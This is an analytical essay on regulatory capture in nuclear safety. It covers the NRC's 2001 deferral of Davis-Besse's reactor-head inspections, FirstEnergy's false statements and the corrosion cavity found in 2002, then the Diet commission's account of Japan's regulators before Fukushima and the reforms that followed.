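The reformed regulator faced a hard decision in 2001 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. The reactor had a steel lid about six inches thick, called the reactor vessel head. Vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them holding the control rods that shut the reactor down. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so the head had a thin stainless steel lining. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let coolant escape.

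Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators at four American reactors found cracked nozzles. Two reactors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had cracks running around the nozzles as well as along them. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the agency's Inspector General, the NRC sent a bulletin on 3 August 2001 to the owners of all 69 US pressurised water reactors. Twelve of these reactors already had cracked nozzles or closely resembled Oconee. The NRC recommended that their owners inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting the reactors down. Owners who wanted to wait had to explain why their reactors would still meet the rules.

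By November, ten of the twelve had complied or agreed to. D.C. Cook, in Michigan, got 19 extra days because the reactor had stood idle for part of the year, which gave any cracks less time to grow. FirstEnergy, which operated the last of the twelve, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002.

The staff based their case on similar reactors. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied Davis-Besse and six other operating reactors. The owners of the other six had inspected them and found cracks in every one, including cracks running around a nozzle in three. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking, and the plant's licence allowed no leakage through this barrier. But nobody had seen a leak, and none of the cracks at other plants had turned out to be an immediate danger.

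FirstEnergy relied on its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 and on its own analyses. It submitted photographs of the head, but NRC staff thought they were too poor to justify an exception. The company also told senior officials how much an extra shutdown would cost and warned that it might affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio. It had trouble booking the specialised inspection equipment, and one NRC engineer thought there were only two sets in the country.

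On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to the agency's executive director. He wrote that without the inspections "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". The executive director and the NRC's lawyers raised no objection, and the order went to the commissioners five days later. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once before, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

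### Two votes in one meeting

Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, told him about the order, and asked what the company could do to persuade the NRC not to issue it. That afternoon, FirstEnergy sent a list of measures. It would shut the reactor down on 16 February and lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, which should slow any cracking. It would also do less maintenance on backup safety systems so that they stayed available, and provide extra training and a dedicated operator to respond to an accident. The compromise date was also the earliest on which FirstEnergy said it could refuel, because it could not get replacement fuel sooner.

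The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff discussed the offer for several hours. The associate director who had called the meeting asked them to choose between the offer and the shutdown order, and three people voted for the order. The associate director then held a second vote on whether a nozzle would blow out, or some other significant safety event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

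The staff had drafted the order on the usual basis that the company must show its plant was safe. By the second vote, they were asking whether they themselves could predict an accident. This was a much easier test for the company, because a company may be unable to show that its plant is safe even when nobody can show that an accident is likely.

The director met the three dissenters, who told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal disagreement. On 29 November he accepted FirstEnergy's offer. The next day, his staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles, but that the plant could run safely until February. The NRC kept no record of who had attended the meeting or how they had voted. It sent FirstEnergy its written reasons a year later.

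Many staff told the Inspector General that they would not act against a company without absolute proof of a violation, although the regulations let the NRC act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" of safety. Proving a leak required an inspection, which required a shutdown. A senior official also mentioned the burden of defending an order in court. FirstEnergy had not threatened to sue, so this was not capture by threat. Its president had told the director that the plant would close before 31 December, without an order, if the NRC phoned to say that its technical staff remained unconvinced.

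### What FirstEnergy said about its inspections

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC between September and November 2001. The subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million, and the department agreed not to prosecute if the subsidiary kept to the terms.

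The false statements were about the inspections that were supposed to justify the delay. A cylindrical structure surrounded the nozzles, so engineers could see them only by pushing a camera through small openings near the bottom. An engineer who inspected the head this way in 1996 noted that he could not complete the plant's procedure for finding boric acid corrosion, and his video showed that he could not see the whole head. In 2001 he reviewed and approved a letter in which the company told the NRC that it had inspected "the entire" head in 1996. In a later letter, the company conceded that the inspection had missed four nozzles in the centre, but still maintained that the entire head had been visible.

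Another letter described a cleaning in 2000 that would allow a good inspection of the bare metal at the next refuelling. The engineer who inspected the head that year knew that it still had substantial boric acid deposits.

The company's calculation of the risk of damage to the reactor core also relied on the false account, because it assumed that the 1996 inspection had been as complete as the letters claimed. When the calculation's author checked this assumption, the engineer who had done the inspection assured him that it was correct.

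FirstEnergy had a clear motive to delay the shutdown. It estimated that a shutdown starting in January would last 45 days, compared with 34 if it waited until the end of March, and that replacement electricity would cost more in January. In *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the Department of Justice said the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections.

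### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 as agreed. Inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, according to the Inspector General, though GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) counts three. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. This was within the range the NRC staff had predicted.

In early March, workers repairing the nozzles found that boric acid leaking through a crack had eaten a hole in the head about 5 inches long, 4 to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep. Nobody had predicted this. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick by the Inspector General's account, still held back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. GAO thought the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed. In 2004 the NRC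 made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months from the day of the shutdown.

An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, despite many signs. From late 1998 to May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid from the containment building's air coolers 28 times, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, disabling them hundreds of times. NRC inspectors knew about these problems and considered them a distraction for the plant's staff.

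A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not remember this, but told GAO he wouldn't have thought the deposits significant. The other inspector thought he might have read the report and assumed the company would clean the head before restarting. So the NRC had put inspectors at the plant, as reformers wanted, but had not taught them what this evidence meant.

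### How much the company's costs mattered

The Inspector General's first finding, and the most damaging to the NRC, was that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Staff acknowledged that they had considered the company's costs, and the director defended this as proper when safety was not affected. The Inspector General concluded that the delay fitted the NRC's official goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" but contradicted the purpose of the August bulletin, which was to get vulnerable plants inspected in time.

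The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for all five commissioners. They rejected four of the five findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises. (The company had never meant to give the dedicated operator only that one task.)

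Meserve's best argument was that the later discovery of corrosion did not make the staff's decision unreasonable, because they had been deciding about cracks, had judged the cracks correctly, and did not know about the corrosion. He also pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and said the draft order was prepared in case FirstEnergy failed to do so.

His appeal to the staff's unanimous agreement is weaker, because it relies on the second vote and leaves out the three people who preferred the order in the first. The director told the Inspector General that he had lacked a regulatory basis for issuing the order. Meserve answered that no senior staff member remembered the director raising this doubt, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. If Meserve was right, the NRC could have enforced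 its deadline and chose not to.

The Inspector General's finding was also narrower than much of the press coverage suggested. George Mulley, one of the officials responsible for the report, told the construction trade magazine ENR that his office stood by it but had not concluded that the staff gave costs too much weight or sacrificed public safety.

GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to support or refute the agency's denial that cost had driven the decision. It also could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had no specific guidance for shutting down a plant and had recorded so little of its reasoning. The NRC therefore lacks its best defence, although the missing records do not prove that its staff had something to hide.

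### A risk estimate above the NRC's own limits

The most obvious alternative to capture is that the NRC made an honest calculation from bad data. GAO reconstructed the calculation with three professors of nuclear engineering. The NRC estimated that a nozzle failure would cause a serious loss of coolant at Davis-Besse with a frequency of 1 in 50 per year. This estimate relied partly on information from FirstEnergy. The company also supplied the probability that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the added frequency of core damage:

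0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500.

For the seven weeks of extra operation, the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 1 in 200,000. (Simple proportion gives roughly 1 in 140,000.)

The professors thought the estimate was too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion. The NRC had also not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, which the professors believed was large enough to make the result of questionable value. FirstEnergy's false account of its inspections probably lowered the estimate further, since a recent, thorough inspection leaves less time for undetected cracks to grow.

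But even this favourable estimate was too high by the NRC's own standards. When a company asked to change its licence, the NRC generally refused if the change added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the frequency of core damage. The Davis-Besse figure was more than five times that. The NRC's suggested limit for a temporary relaxation of the rules was 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times higher.

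| Measure | NRC estimate for Davis-Besse | Level above which NRC guidance counted against approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added frequency of core damage, per year | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Added probability over seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Better data would almost certainly have raised the estimate, so bad data does not explain why the NRC accepted it. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed having used this estimate, though it appears in the explanation they sent FirstEnergy in December 2002. One official ignored the estimate when he recommended accepting the offer, while others said they had relied on it heavily.

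### Two failures with different causes

The NRC let Davis-Besse run past the deadline, and for years it failed to recognise the corrosion. The three questions have different answers for each of these mistakes.

The delay harmed the public interest, though probably not by much. It exposed people to seven more weeks of a risk above the NRC's guidelines, at a plant that was probably breaking its licence. Industry influence helped cause the delay, since FirstEnergy asked for a later date, described its costs to the officials who would decide, and supplied false evidence that waiting was safe.

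The best evidence of what an independent regulator would have done comes from the NRC's own staff, who had rejected the company's photographs and drafted an order before they knew about the corrosion. An independent regulator with the same file would not have known that the 1996 inspection was incomplete either, but it would have had enough reason to insist on the deadline. It might still have allowed some delay. The NRC had picked 31 December for practical reasons, and the commissioners' assistants reasonably asked why 5 January would be more dangerous. Inspection equipment was also scarce, so a plant might have sat idle waiting for it. A regulator could grant a few weeks on those grounds without favouring anyone, but it should then have been able to explain why the risk was acceptable.

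The delay therefore looks like a mild case of capture under the definition used here, made easier by deception. FirstEnergy appealed directly to costs, and the officials it addressed worked for an agency that had told them to reduce the burden on companies. The delay does not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard, because it was a single decision. The NRC also held most of the other vulnerable plants to its deadline and got FirstEnergy to give up six weeks of the delay it wanted. The Inspector General did not trace where the goal of reducing regulatory burden came from. The case for capture would be stronger if the industry had lobbied for that goal, but if Congress had demanded it for its own reasons, political direction would explain part of the outcome.

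The corrosion was far more dangerous, but the evidence for capture is weaker here. FirstEnergy concealed the state of the head, but the NRC also had evidence it did not understand. In a 1994 memo, its staff recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but they calculated that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure and did not treat it as urgent.

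Regulators abroad were more careful. France required extensive inspections of the nozzles at every refuelling, with the insulation removed, which led to the replacement of many heads. Japan replaced the heads it considered most vulnerable before finding any cracks. The NRC's more relaxed approach saved American companies money, which is consistent with cultural capture. But ignorance and bad management explain most of this failure. GAO described poor communication, thin staffing and inspectors who lacked the necessary knowledge, and it did not report that any company had persuaded the NRC to ignore boric acid.

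### What had improved since 1979, and what had not

The NRC had become much better at spreading a warning. After the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, it never told other plants what their operators should do, but within months of the discovery at Oconee it had contacted every owner of a similar reactor. It got most of the vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. Its engineers were also willing to draft a shutdown order based on evidence from other plants.

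Some of the post-1979 reforms had not lasted. In 1999, to save resources, the NRC abolished its office for analysing operating experience, which had about 33 staff, and moved the work elsewhere. GAO thought this might have worsened the NRC's ignorance, but noted that the office had not flagged boric acid corrosion as a major problem. Inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, even though critics would later accuse the NRC of being too cautious.

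Before Three Mile Island, NRC reviewers had neglected equipment that lacked the "safety-related" label. The oversight system the NRC adopted in 2000 also led it to overlook equipment problems, because inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance. They stopped reporting the leakage at Davis-Besse because it was below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the cavity had been about one-fortieth of that limit. Until the cavity was discovered, the plant received only "green" ratings, the best available, and the NRC gave it less attention because it seemed well run. The industry's peer reviews had not found the corrosion either.

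The NRC still depended on companies for its evidence. It fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine in its history. When the Department of Justice later announced its own penalty, the NRC (2006) said the central failure was that the company had not provided complete information. That was a fair complaint, but an inspector with a camera could have checked the head during any of the three refuellings.

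An internal task force made 51 recommendations after the discovery. The NRC accepted all but two, one of which was to review how companies weigh costs when deciding on repairs. The NRC trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and required more thorough examinations of reactor heads. GAO also wanted specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and a method for spotting a company whose commitment to safety was slipping. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient and that the second proposal would draw it into managing the plants.

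## Japan's regulators before Fukushima and the Diet commission's finding of capture

In 1974 Congress took reactor licensing away from the agency that promoted nuclear power, so the regulator that let Davis-Besse keep running was at least formally independent. Japan's main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was by contrast part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power and also supervised the electricity companies.

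After three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the Diet, Japan's parliament, created an independent commission to investigate the causes. The English summary of its work, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), called the accident "manmade" and described the relationship between regulators and industry as "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". The Kemeny Commission had not used that term in its findings on the NRC. The evidence of capture in Japan is much stronger for some decisions than for others.

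### Who regulated the reactors

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001, reviewed the safety of power reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, then checked NISA's reviews against guidelines the NSC had written, according to *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*, a chapter from the interim report of a government inquiry separate from the Diet commission's.

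On paper, then, every reactor got a second look from a body outside the ministry. But the NSC had also begun inside a promotional agency, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, point out. It started as part of the Science and Technology Agency, which the government had set up in the 1950s to help develop the nuclear industry. It wrote guidelines but never turned them into legally binding safety rules. (Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the Diet's commission, so this article is partly a defence of its findings.)

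The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi and was the most powerful of Japan's ten electricity companies. The companies dealt with their regulators partly through the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), a voluntary association that lobbied for them. This allowed a company to oppose a new rule without objecting in its own name.

### The accident and the inquiry

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the three reactors then running shut down automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level. The reactor buildings stood at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4. The water disabled all but one of the emergency generators, along with electrical panels and most of the batteries the operators needed, so they could not cool the reactors properly or read their instruments. The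 fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated, and hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. NAIIC estimated that the plant released a sixth as much radioactivity as Chernobyl, measured in iodine equivalent.

The Diet had never created an independent commission of this kind. Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. The nine other members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a science journalist and the head of the commerce society in Okuma, a town beside the plant. All ten took office in December 2011 and reported the following July. The law let them demand documents and ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers, but they never needed the Diet's powers because every witness they wanted cooperated.

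The Diet commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, though that total may count some people more than once. It made over 2,000 requests for documents and used its legal power to demand them for 13 items. It also questioned 38 witnesses at 19 public meetings, most of whom had held responsible posts at the time of the accident.

The commission (NAIIC) published its full findings in Japanese as *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*. According to NAIIC's *Reports* (2012), this version prevails over the English one where the two conflict. They differ on some important points, including which regulator was responsible for the episode that readers most often cite as proof of capture.

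### Reasons written by the companies

That episode concerned station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from the grid and the emergency generators. NAIIC wrote in its English summary that NISA had told the companies they need not consider a blackout, because one was improbable and other measures were in place. NISA then asked them to write a report giving suitable reasons for this conclusion. NISA did not answer several requests for evidence of this, and the commission had to use its legal power to get it.

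In its Japanese report, the Diet commission (NAIIC) attributed the decision to the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC). In 1993 the NSC concluded that a total loss of power was unlikely and that plants could withstand a blackout for long enough. It then maintained that nobody needed to plan for a long blackout, and it had the companies write the justification. The Japanese account is more credible than one that attributes the decision to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), because NISA did not exist in 1993. NISA may have held the documents by 2012, which would explain why NAIIC had to demand them from it.

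The decision left people near the plants exposed to serious danger. TEPCO's manual for severe accidents had no instructions for a long blackout and relied on operators being able to read their instruments. Kurokawa and his co-author link this gap to the guidelines, which did not require companies to consider a long blackout.

It is less clear that the companies caused the decision. According to the English account, the regulator had decided before it asked for the reasons, so the companies' report can't have persuaded it. The companies may have persuaded it earlier by other means, but the commission does not explain in its conclusions where the idea came from. The episode does show an extreme form of information dependence. The regulator had the companies write an argument for a conclusion it had already reached, instead of checking their argument for mistakes, and the companies stood to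 save money if the argument succeeded.

A more independent regulator would probably have asked for more protection against power loss. Japanese officials discussed following other countries that had introduced rules on blackouts. They also discussed the reliability of the batteries that supply direct current when all other power sources fail, but they did not change the guideline on either point before the accident.

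Even so, a blackout rule like those abroad might not have prevented the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Blackout plans normally assumed that the batteries would keep working, but the tsunami also disabled the batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4.

### Voluntary protection against severe accidents

Severe accidents go beyond the design basis and badly damage the reactor core. In 1991 a panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) concluded that preparing for them depended on a company's technical knowledge and ability to improvise, and that safety regulation should therefore not prescribe the details. As a result, each company decided for itself how to prepare.

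Leaving the details of accident planning to the companies made some sense, because no rulebook can list every way a damaged reactor might behave, and a company that merely complies with a list may be badly prepared for anything else. But regulators could still have required the companies to plan for earthquakes and tsunamis. The companies' plans covered operator mistakes and equipment faults inside the plant but ignored both of these hazards.

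The backup equipment they chose was also less robust than it needed to be. Because installing it was voluntary, it did not have to meet the standards for ordinary safety equipment, even though it was meant to take over when that equipment failed. An earthquake strong enough to disable the ordinary equipment would probably have disabled the backup first.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends five successive layers of protection for nuclear plants, the last two of which cover severe accidents and emergency response outside the plant. Testimony to the Diet commission showed that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had known the country covered only the first three layers and had tolerated the gap.

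Around 2010, the regulators began moving towards compulsory measures, as other countries had done. The companies lobbied hard against this through FEPC. NAIIC found that the companies' plans for negotiating with the regulators repeatedly aimed to prevent new rules from causing them trouble in lawsuits or leading to backfitting that would reduce the operating time of existing reactors.

This is the commission's best evidence of capture. It identifies an organisation, its aims and the regulatory change it wanted to prevent. The regulators had been moving towards that change before the companies intervened. In 1975 the American trade association also objected to control-room instruments because they were for accidents beyond the design basis. The Japanese evidence is stronger because FEPC pursued the same aims over more than one requirement.

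However, the lobbying that the commission documented best came shortly before the accident, so even an unopposed rule might not have led to new equipment at Fukushima Daiichi by March 2011. The most harmful delay began with the 1991 decision, and the commission's conclusions do not show that the companies had pressed for that decision. The NSC may have sincerely believed that severe accidents were a matter for operators, but after twenty years of watching other countries regulate them, it had much less excuse for not examining that belief.

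The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International summarized the commission's finding as NISA basically letting TEPCO regulate itself, which is almost literally true for severe accidents.

### A seismic review that ran seven years late

When TEPCO applied to build the first three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1960s, seismologists thought the area had fairly low seismic activity. The designers had to show that the plant's safety functions would keep working in shaking of up to 265 gal (265 cm/s², or about 27% of the acceleration due to gravity). That estimate was very low by later standards but could have been an honest error.

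The regulators' later conduct is harder to defend. In 2006 the NSC revised its earthquake guideline, and NISA asked every company to reassess its existing plants, which became known as the "backcheck". TEPCO raised the assumed shaking at Fukushima Daiichi to 600 gal. In March 2008 it submitted an interim report on Unit 5, in which it concluded that the reactor was safe at that level.

For that reactor, TEPCO had checked the building and only seven of the many pieces of equipment and piping important to safety. NISA accepted the report anyway. In 2009 the company submitted similarly limited reports for the other five units.

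The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO moved its internal deadline to January 2016. Its preliminary calculations showed that the plant needed many reinforcements to meet the new guideline, but by the day of the earthquake the company had made none of them on Units 1, 2 or 3. NISA also knew that the work was necessary and overdue, but it treated the matter as the company's responsibility and let the delay continue.

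NAIIC could not determine whether the missing work contributed to the accident. It thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. Workers had seen water escaping on the fourth floor of the reactor building, and operators had switched off a cooling system to check for leaks because the pressure was falling quickly. There was also no record of the unit's relief valve opening, as it should have in an accident. One passage of the English summary presents earthquake damage at Unit 1 as established, but in the Japanese report the commission said only that it could not rule out such damage.

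The delay counts as harm to the public regardless of what happened at Unit 1, because it left people living near a plant that both its owner and its regulator knew did not meet current standards.

According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, Japan had no legal framework for backfitting, which means forcing existing plants to meet new requirements. Even an independent regulator with NISA's powers therefore could not simply have ordered the reinforcements. But it could have rejected an interim report that covered so little, or told the public that TEPCO had missed its deadline. NISA did neither, and it didn't properly supervise TEPCO's progress.

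The industry also contributed to the lack of a backfitting law. Companies had consistently resisted backfitting, and NAIIC listed the "neutering" of revisions to the earthquake guideline among its examples of capture. If the companies' resistance kept regulators weak, NISA's lack of power does not rule out capture, because some of the industry's influence came earlier, when officials were deciding what the rules should be.

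Capture seems a better explanation for the missed deadline than management failure, though both are plausible. An overworked agency might lose track of dozens of reviews, but NISA knew that this one was late. Overlooking the delay saved TEPCO a great deal of trouble, and the commission found that both sides negotiated from the premise that existing reactors would keep operating. However, no document in the commission's conclusions records TEPCO asking NISA to overlook the delay.

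### The tsunami that NISA and TEPCO had discussed

By 2006, NISA and TEPCO had worked out fairly accurately how a tsunami could destroy the plant. A wave higher than the ground under the buildings would cut off all power. A smaller wave could still stop the seawater pumps and damage the core if it exceeded the height calculated by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method. TEPCO took no adequate precautions, and NISA knew this but gave the company no specific instructions.

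NAIIC concluded that NISA and TEPCO had recognised both what a large wave would do to the plant and that they had no good grounds for thinking such a wave would almost never come. With such grounds, a regulator could reasonably have left the plant running. But researchers had repeatedly warned since the plant's construction that waves could exceed the original estimate.

The industry influenced this decision most clearly through the engineers' method for calculating tsunami heights. The Society developed the method through what the commission called an opaque process in which the electricity companies were deeply involved. NISA then adopted it as the standard without examining it closely. A company could therefore submit a figure calculated this way, and NISA could accept it without asking whether the companies had shaped the method to suit themselves.

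This resembles the invented flood case, in which a company chose the records that the regulator relied on, except that here the industry had helped to create the method of measurement. The companies did not need to falsify anything. Asking them for help was reasonable, since they employed many of the engineers who understood coastal plants. The main fault was NISA's failure to check the result.

TEPCO was inconsistent about probability. It used a low estimate of how often large tsunamis would occur to justify doing nothing, although NAIIC considered the procedure behind that estimate unfair. At the same time, it argued that assessing tsunami safety by probability was too uncertain, and used this as a reason to postpone a full assessment. NISA should have insisted that the company either rely on the probabilities or stop citing them.

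The commission also found that NISA had reviewed the tsunami assumptions in private and kept no records. Outside seismologists therefore could not challenge the assumptions. The missing records make it harder to prove what TEPCO asked for, and they also leave NISA without evidence that it weighed the danger properly. The NRC's poor records had similarly weakened its defence over Davis-Besse.

An independent regulator would probably have demanded at least some protection. Sealing a few rooms or moving spare generators uphill would have cost much less than raising the whole plant's defences, and would not have required precise knowledge of the next wave. The case for capture is therefore reasonably strong. It rests on the industry's part in the method and on NISA's tolerance of obvious stalling, and a record of how the companies had influenced the method's figures would strengthen it.

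### Precautions that the industry did not block

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. The requirements, known as B.5.b, included equipment and training for a complete loss of power. NISA learned of them but did not pass them on to the Japanese companies. NAIIC thought NISA could have told the companies what they needed to know without revealing sensitive security details, and that doing so might have prevented the accident.

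This was a serious failure, but it is a poor example of capture. TEPCO could hardly have persuaded NISA to drop requirements that NISA had not told it about. A better explanation is secrecy, along with the lack of interest in foreign practice that the commission saw in the regulators generally. The American regulator had similarly failed to tell other plants what their operators should learn from the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. In both cases the regulator had information that would have helped the industry as well as the public.

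The regulators' work on emergency planning also went wrong for reasons that had little to do with lobbying. In 2006 the NSC began to revise its guidelines to match international standards for protecting residents. According to the Japanese report, NISA feared that the new standards would make people near the plants anxious. It also worried about the effect on a government plan to burn fuel containing plutonium in ordinary reactors. The NSC failed to explain convincingly how residents would benefit, and the regulators effectively shelved the change. (In the English summary, NAIIC attributed these fears to the NSC instead.)

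A year later, an earthquake in Niigata showed that a natural disaster and a nuclear accident could happen together. NISA still considered this very unlikely, but it tried to improve planning for it. Other government agencies and some of the local authorities that hosted nuclear plants objected to the burden, and NISA had not overcome their objections by March 2011.

This seriously harmed the public. When the government ordered the first evacuation, only about 20% of residents in the host towns knew there had been an accident. Some people fled to places with higher radiation. At least 60 patients from hospitals and care homes within 20 kilometres of the plant died by the end of March, after staff struggled to find transport and somewhere to take them.

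NISA's fear of alarming residents was similar to what the Kemeny Commission found in the United States, where officials had neglected evacuation plans partly to avoid public concern. Companies in both countries benefited from public confidence, but the documented resistance in Japan came from inside government. When a regulator protects a national energy programme, its conduct is closer to political direction than to capture, even if no minister ordered it.

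### Why the regulators gave way

The Diet commission (NAIIC) described a reversal of roles, in which the companies had come to control the regulators that were supposed to control them.

Regulators knew less about the technology than the companies did. This gap counts as part of the mechanism of capture because TEPCO exploited it when arguing against new rules. A regulator cannot easily reject an engineer's claim that a modification is unnecessary if nobody on its staff can check it. The commission accused officials of uncritically accepting the regulatory models that FEPC proposed.

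The fear of lawsuits was more unusual. Opponents of nuclear power could challenge a reactor in court, and a new safety requirement might help them argue that the plant had not been safe enough before. TEPCO worried that it would lose cases or have to shut reactors down, and the regulators worried that they would have to defend their earlier approval of those reactors.

Both sides therefore started from the premise that the plants were already safe, and looked for compromises that would let them avoid, weaken or postpone any finding that contradicted it. The regulators had told the public for years that the safety of nuclear power was assured, so they could not easily announce that safety needed a great deal of improvement.

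This shared belief looks like cultural capture, and the companies certainly encouraged it, but the regulators also had their own reasons for holding it. An official who has approved a reactor would find it embarrassing to admit a mistake, even without industry lobbying. Carpenter warns that a regulator may do what an industry wants without the industry having caused it, and some of what the commission called capture was probably a regulator protecting itself. A regulator that never spoke to TEPCO but faced the same lawsuits might also have been reluctant to tighten the rules.

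NISA's parent ministry, METI, wanted nuclear power to expand, and NAIIC thought TEPCO's power over the regulator came from its close relationship with the ministry. If TEPCO used METI to put pressure on NISA, this was indirect capture. But if METI would have wanted the same leniency anyway, because reactors reduced Japan's dependence on imported oil, political direction explains at least as much as capture does. The commission gave good evidence that TEPCO and METI were close, but less evidence of which one led the other in any particular decision.

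In a footnote to the Japanese conclusions, the commission wrote that the collapse of oversight could also be explained by regulatory capture. That wording is more guarded than its language about captives and leaves room for other explanations. Still, the commission made a stronger case for capture than either American inquiry had. FEPC's repeated efforts to prevent backfitting and avoid trouble in court come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires deliberate action by the industry and a consistent shift of regulation in its favour.

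### Careers and the revolving door

Evidence that officials moved between regulator and industry is thin. The Washington Times (2011) described such movement as part of a culture of complacency and the government's policy as trusting TEPCO without verifying. Its leading example was Tokio Kano, who joined TEPCO in 1957 and became a leader of its nuclear unit in 1989. By 1998 he had entered parliament in a seat associated with Japan's largest business lobby.

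Kano's career shows that the industry had access to lawmakers, which matters because parliament could have given NISA the power to require backfitting. But because he joined the legislature rather than the regulator, his career does not explain why NISA accepted an incomplete earthquake report or failed to act on tsunami risk.

NAIIC put more emphasis on people who spent their whole careers in one organisation. In the preface to the Japanese report, Kurokawa described ministries and companies that hired new graduates, kept them for life and promoted them by seniority. These people learned to follow precedent and defend their organisation. A NISA official in such a system could damage his career by contradicting a predecessor's approval, even if no company offered or threatened anything. The commission's conclusions do not identify an official who relaxed a rule in the hope of a job at a utility,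 so material inducement remains the least supported of the possible mechanisms.

### What the commission wanted changed

The commission warned that "replacing people or changing the names of institutions will not solve the problems." Several of its seven recommendations addressed the ways it thought the industry had gained influence.

The new regulator should be independent of the companies, of politicians and of any government body that promoted nuclear power. It should keep minutes of its negotiations with all of them and, in principle, publish the minutes. An outside body would draw up a list of candidates for commissioner, and the Diet would choose from that list. The regulator should also train its staff to international standards, with help from foreign experts, and apply a "no-return rule" without exception. This rule stops officials from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear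 power, so officials have less reason to please those ministries.

NAIIC wanted similar openness about contacts between the government and the electricity companies. It also proposed that the companies monitor one another's safety standards, and that the Diet organise audits of the companies with the right to enter their premises. The right of entry was probably the more important safeguard, because peer monitoring had existed in the United States since 1979 and had missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

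In its proposal on backfitting, the commission wanted the law to distinguish clearly between old reactors that had to close under new rules and those that could continue with a second-best measure. It saw that a regulator might avoid improving its rules if each improvement could force plants to close. The proposal would have addressed one of the regulators' main motives for delay, although they would still have had to defend past approvals in court.

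The remaining recommendations covered the government's crisis management, its duties towards residents, further independent investigations, and a permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator. This committee would have its own independent experts and call the regulator to regular hearings, where people outside the ministry could question delays such as a review being seven years late.

The government acted quickly on some of this. The Diet amended the law in June 2012, shortly before the commission reported. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both NISA and the NSC that September, and compulsory backfitting took effect in July 2013.

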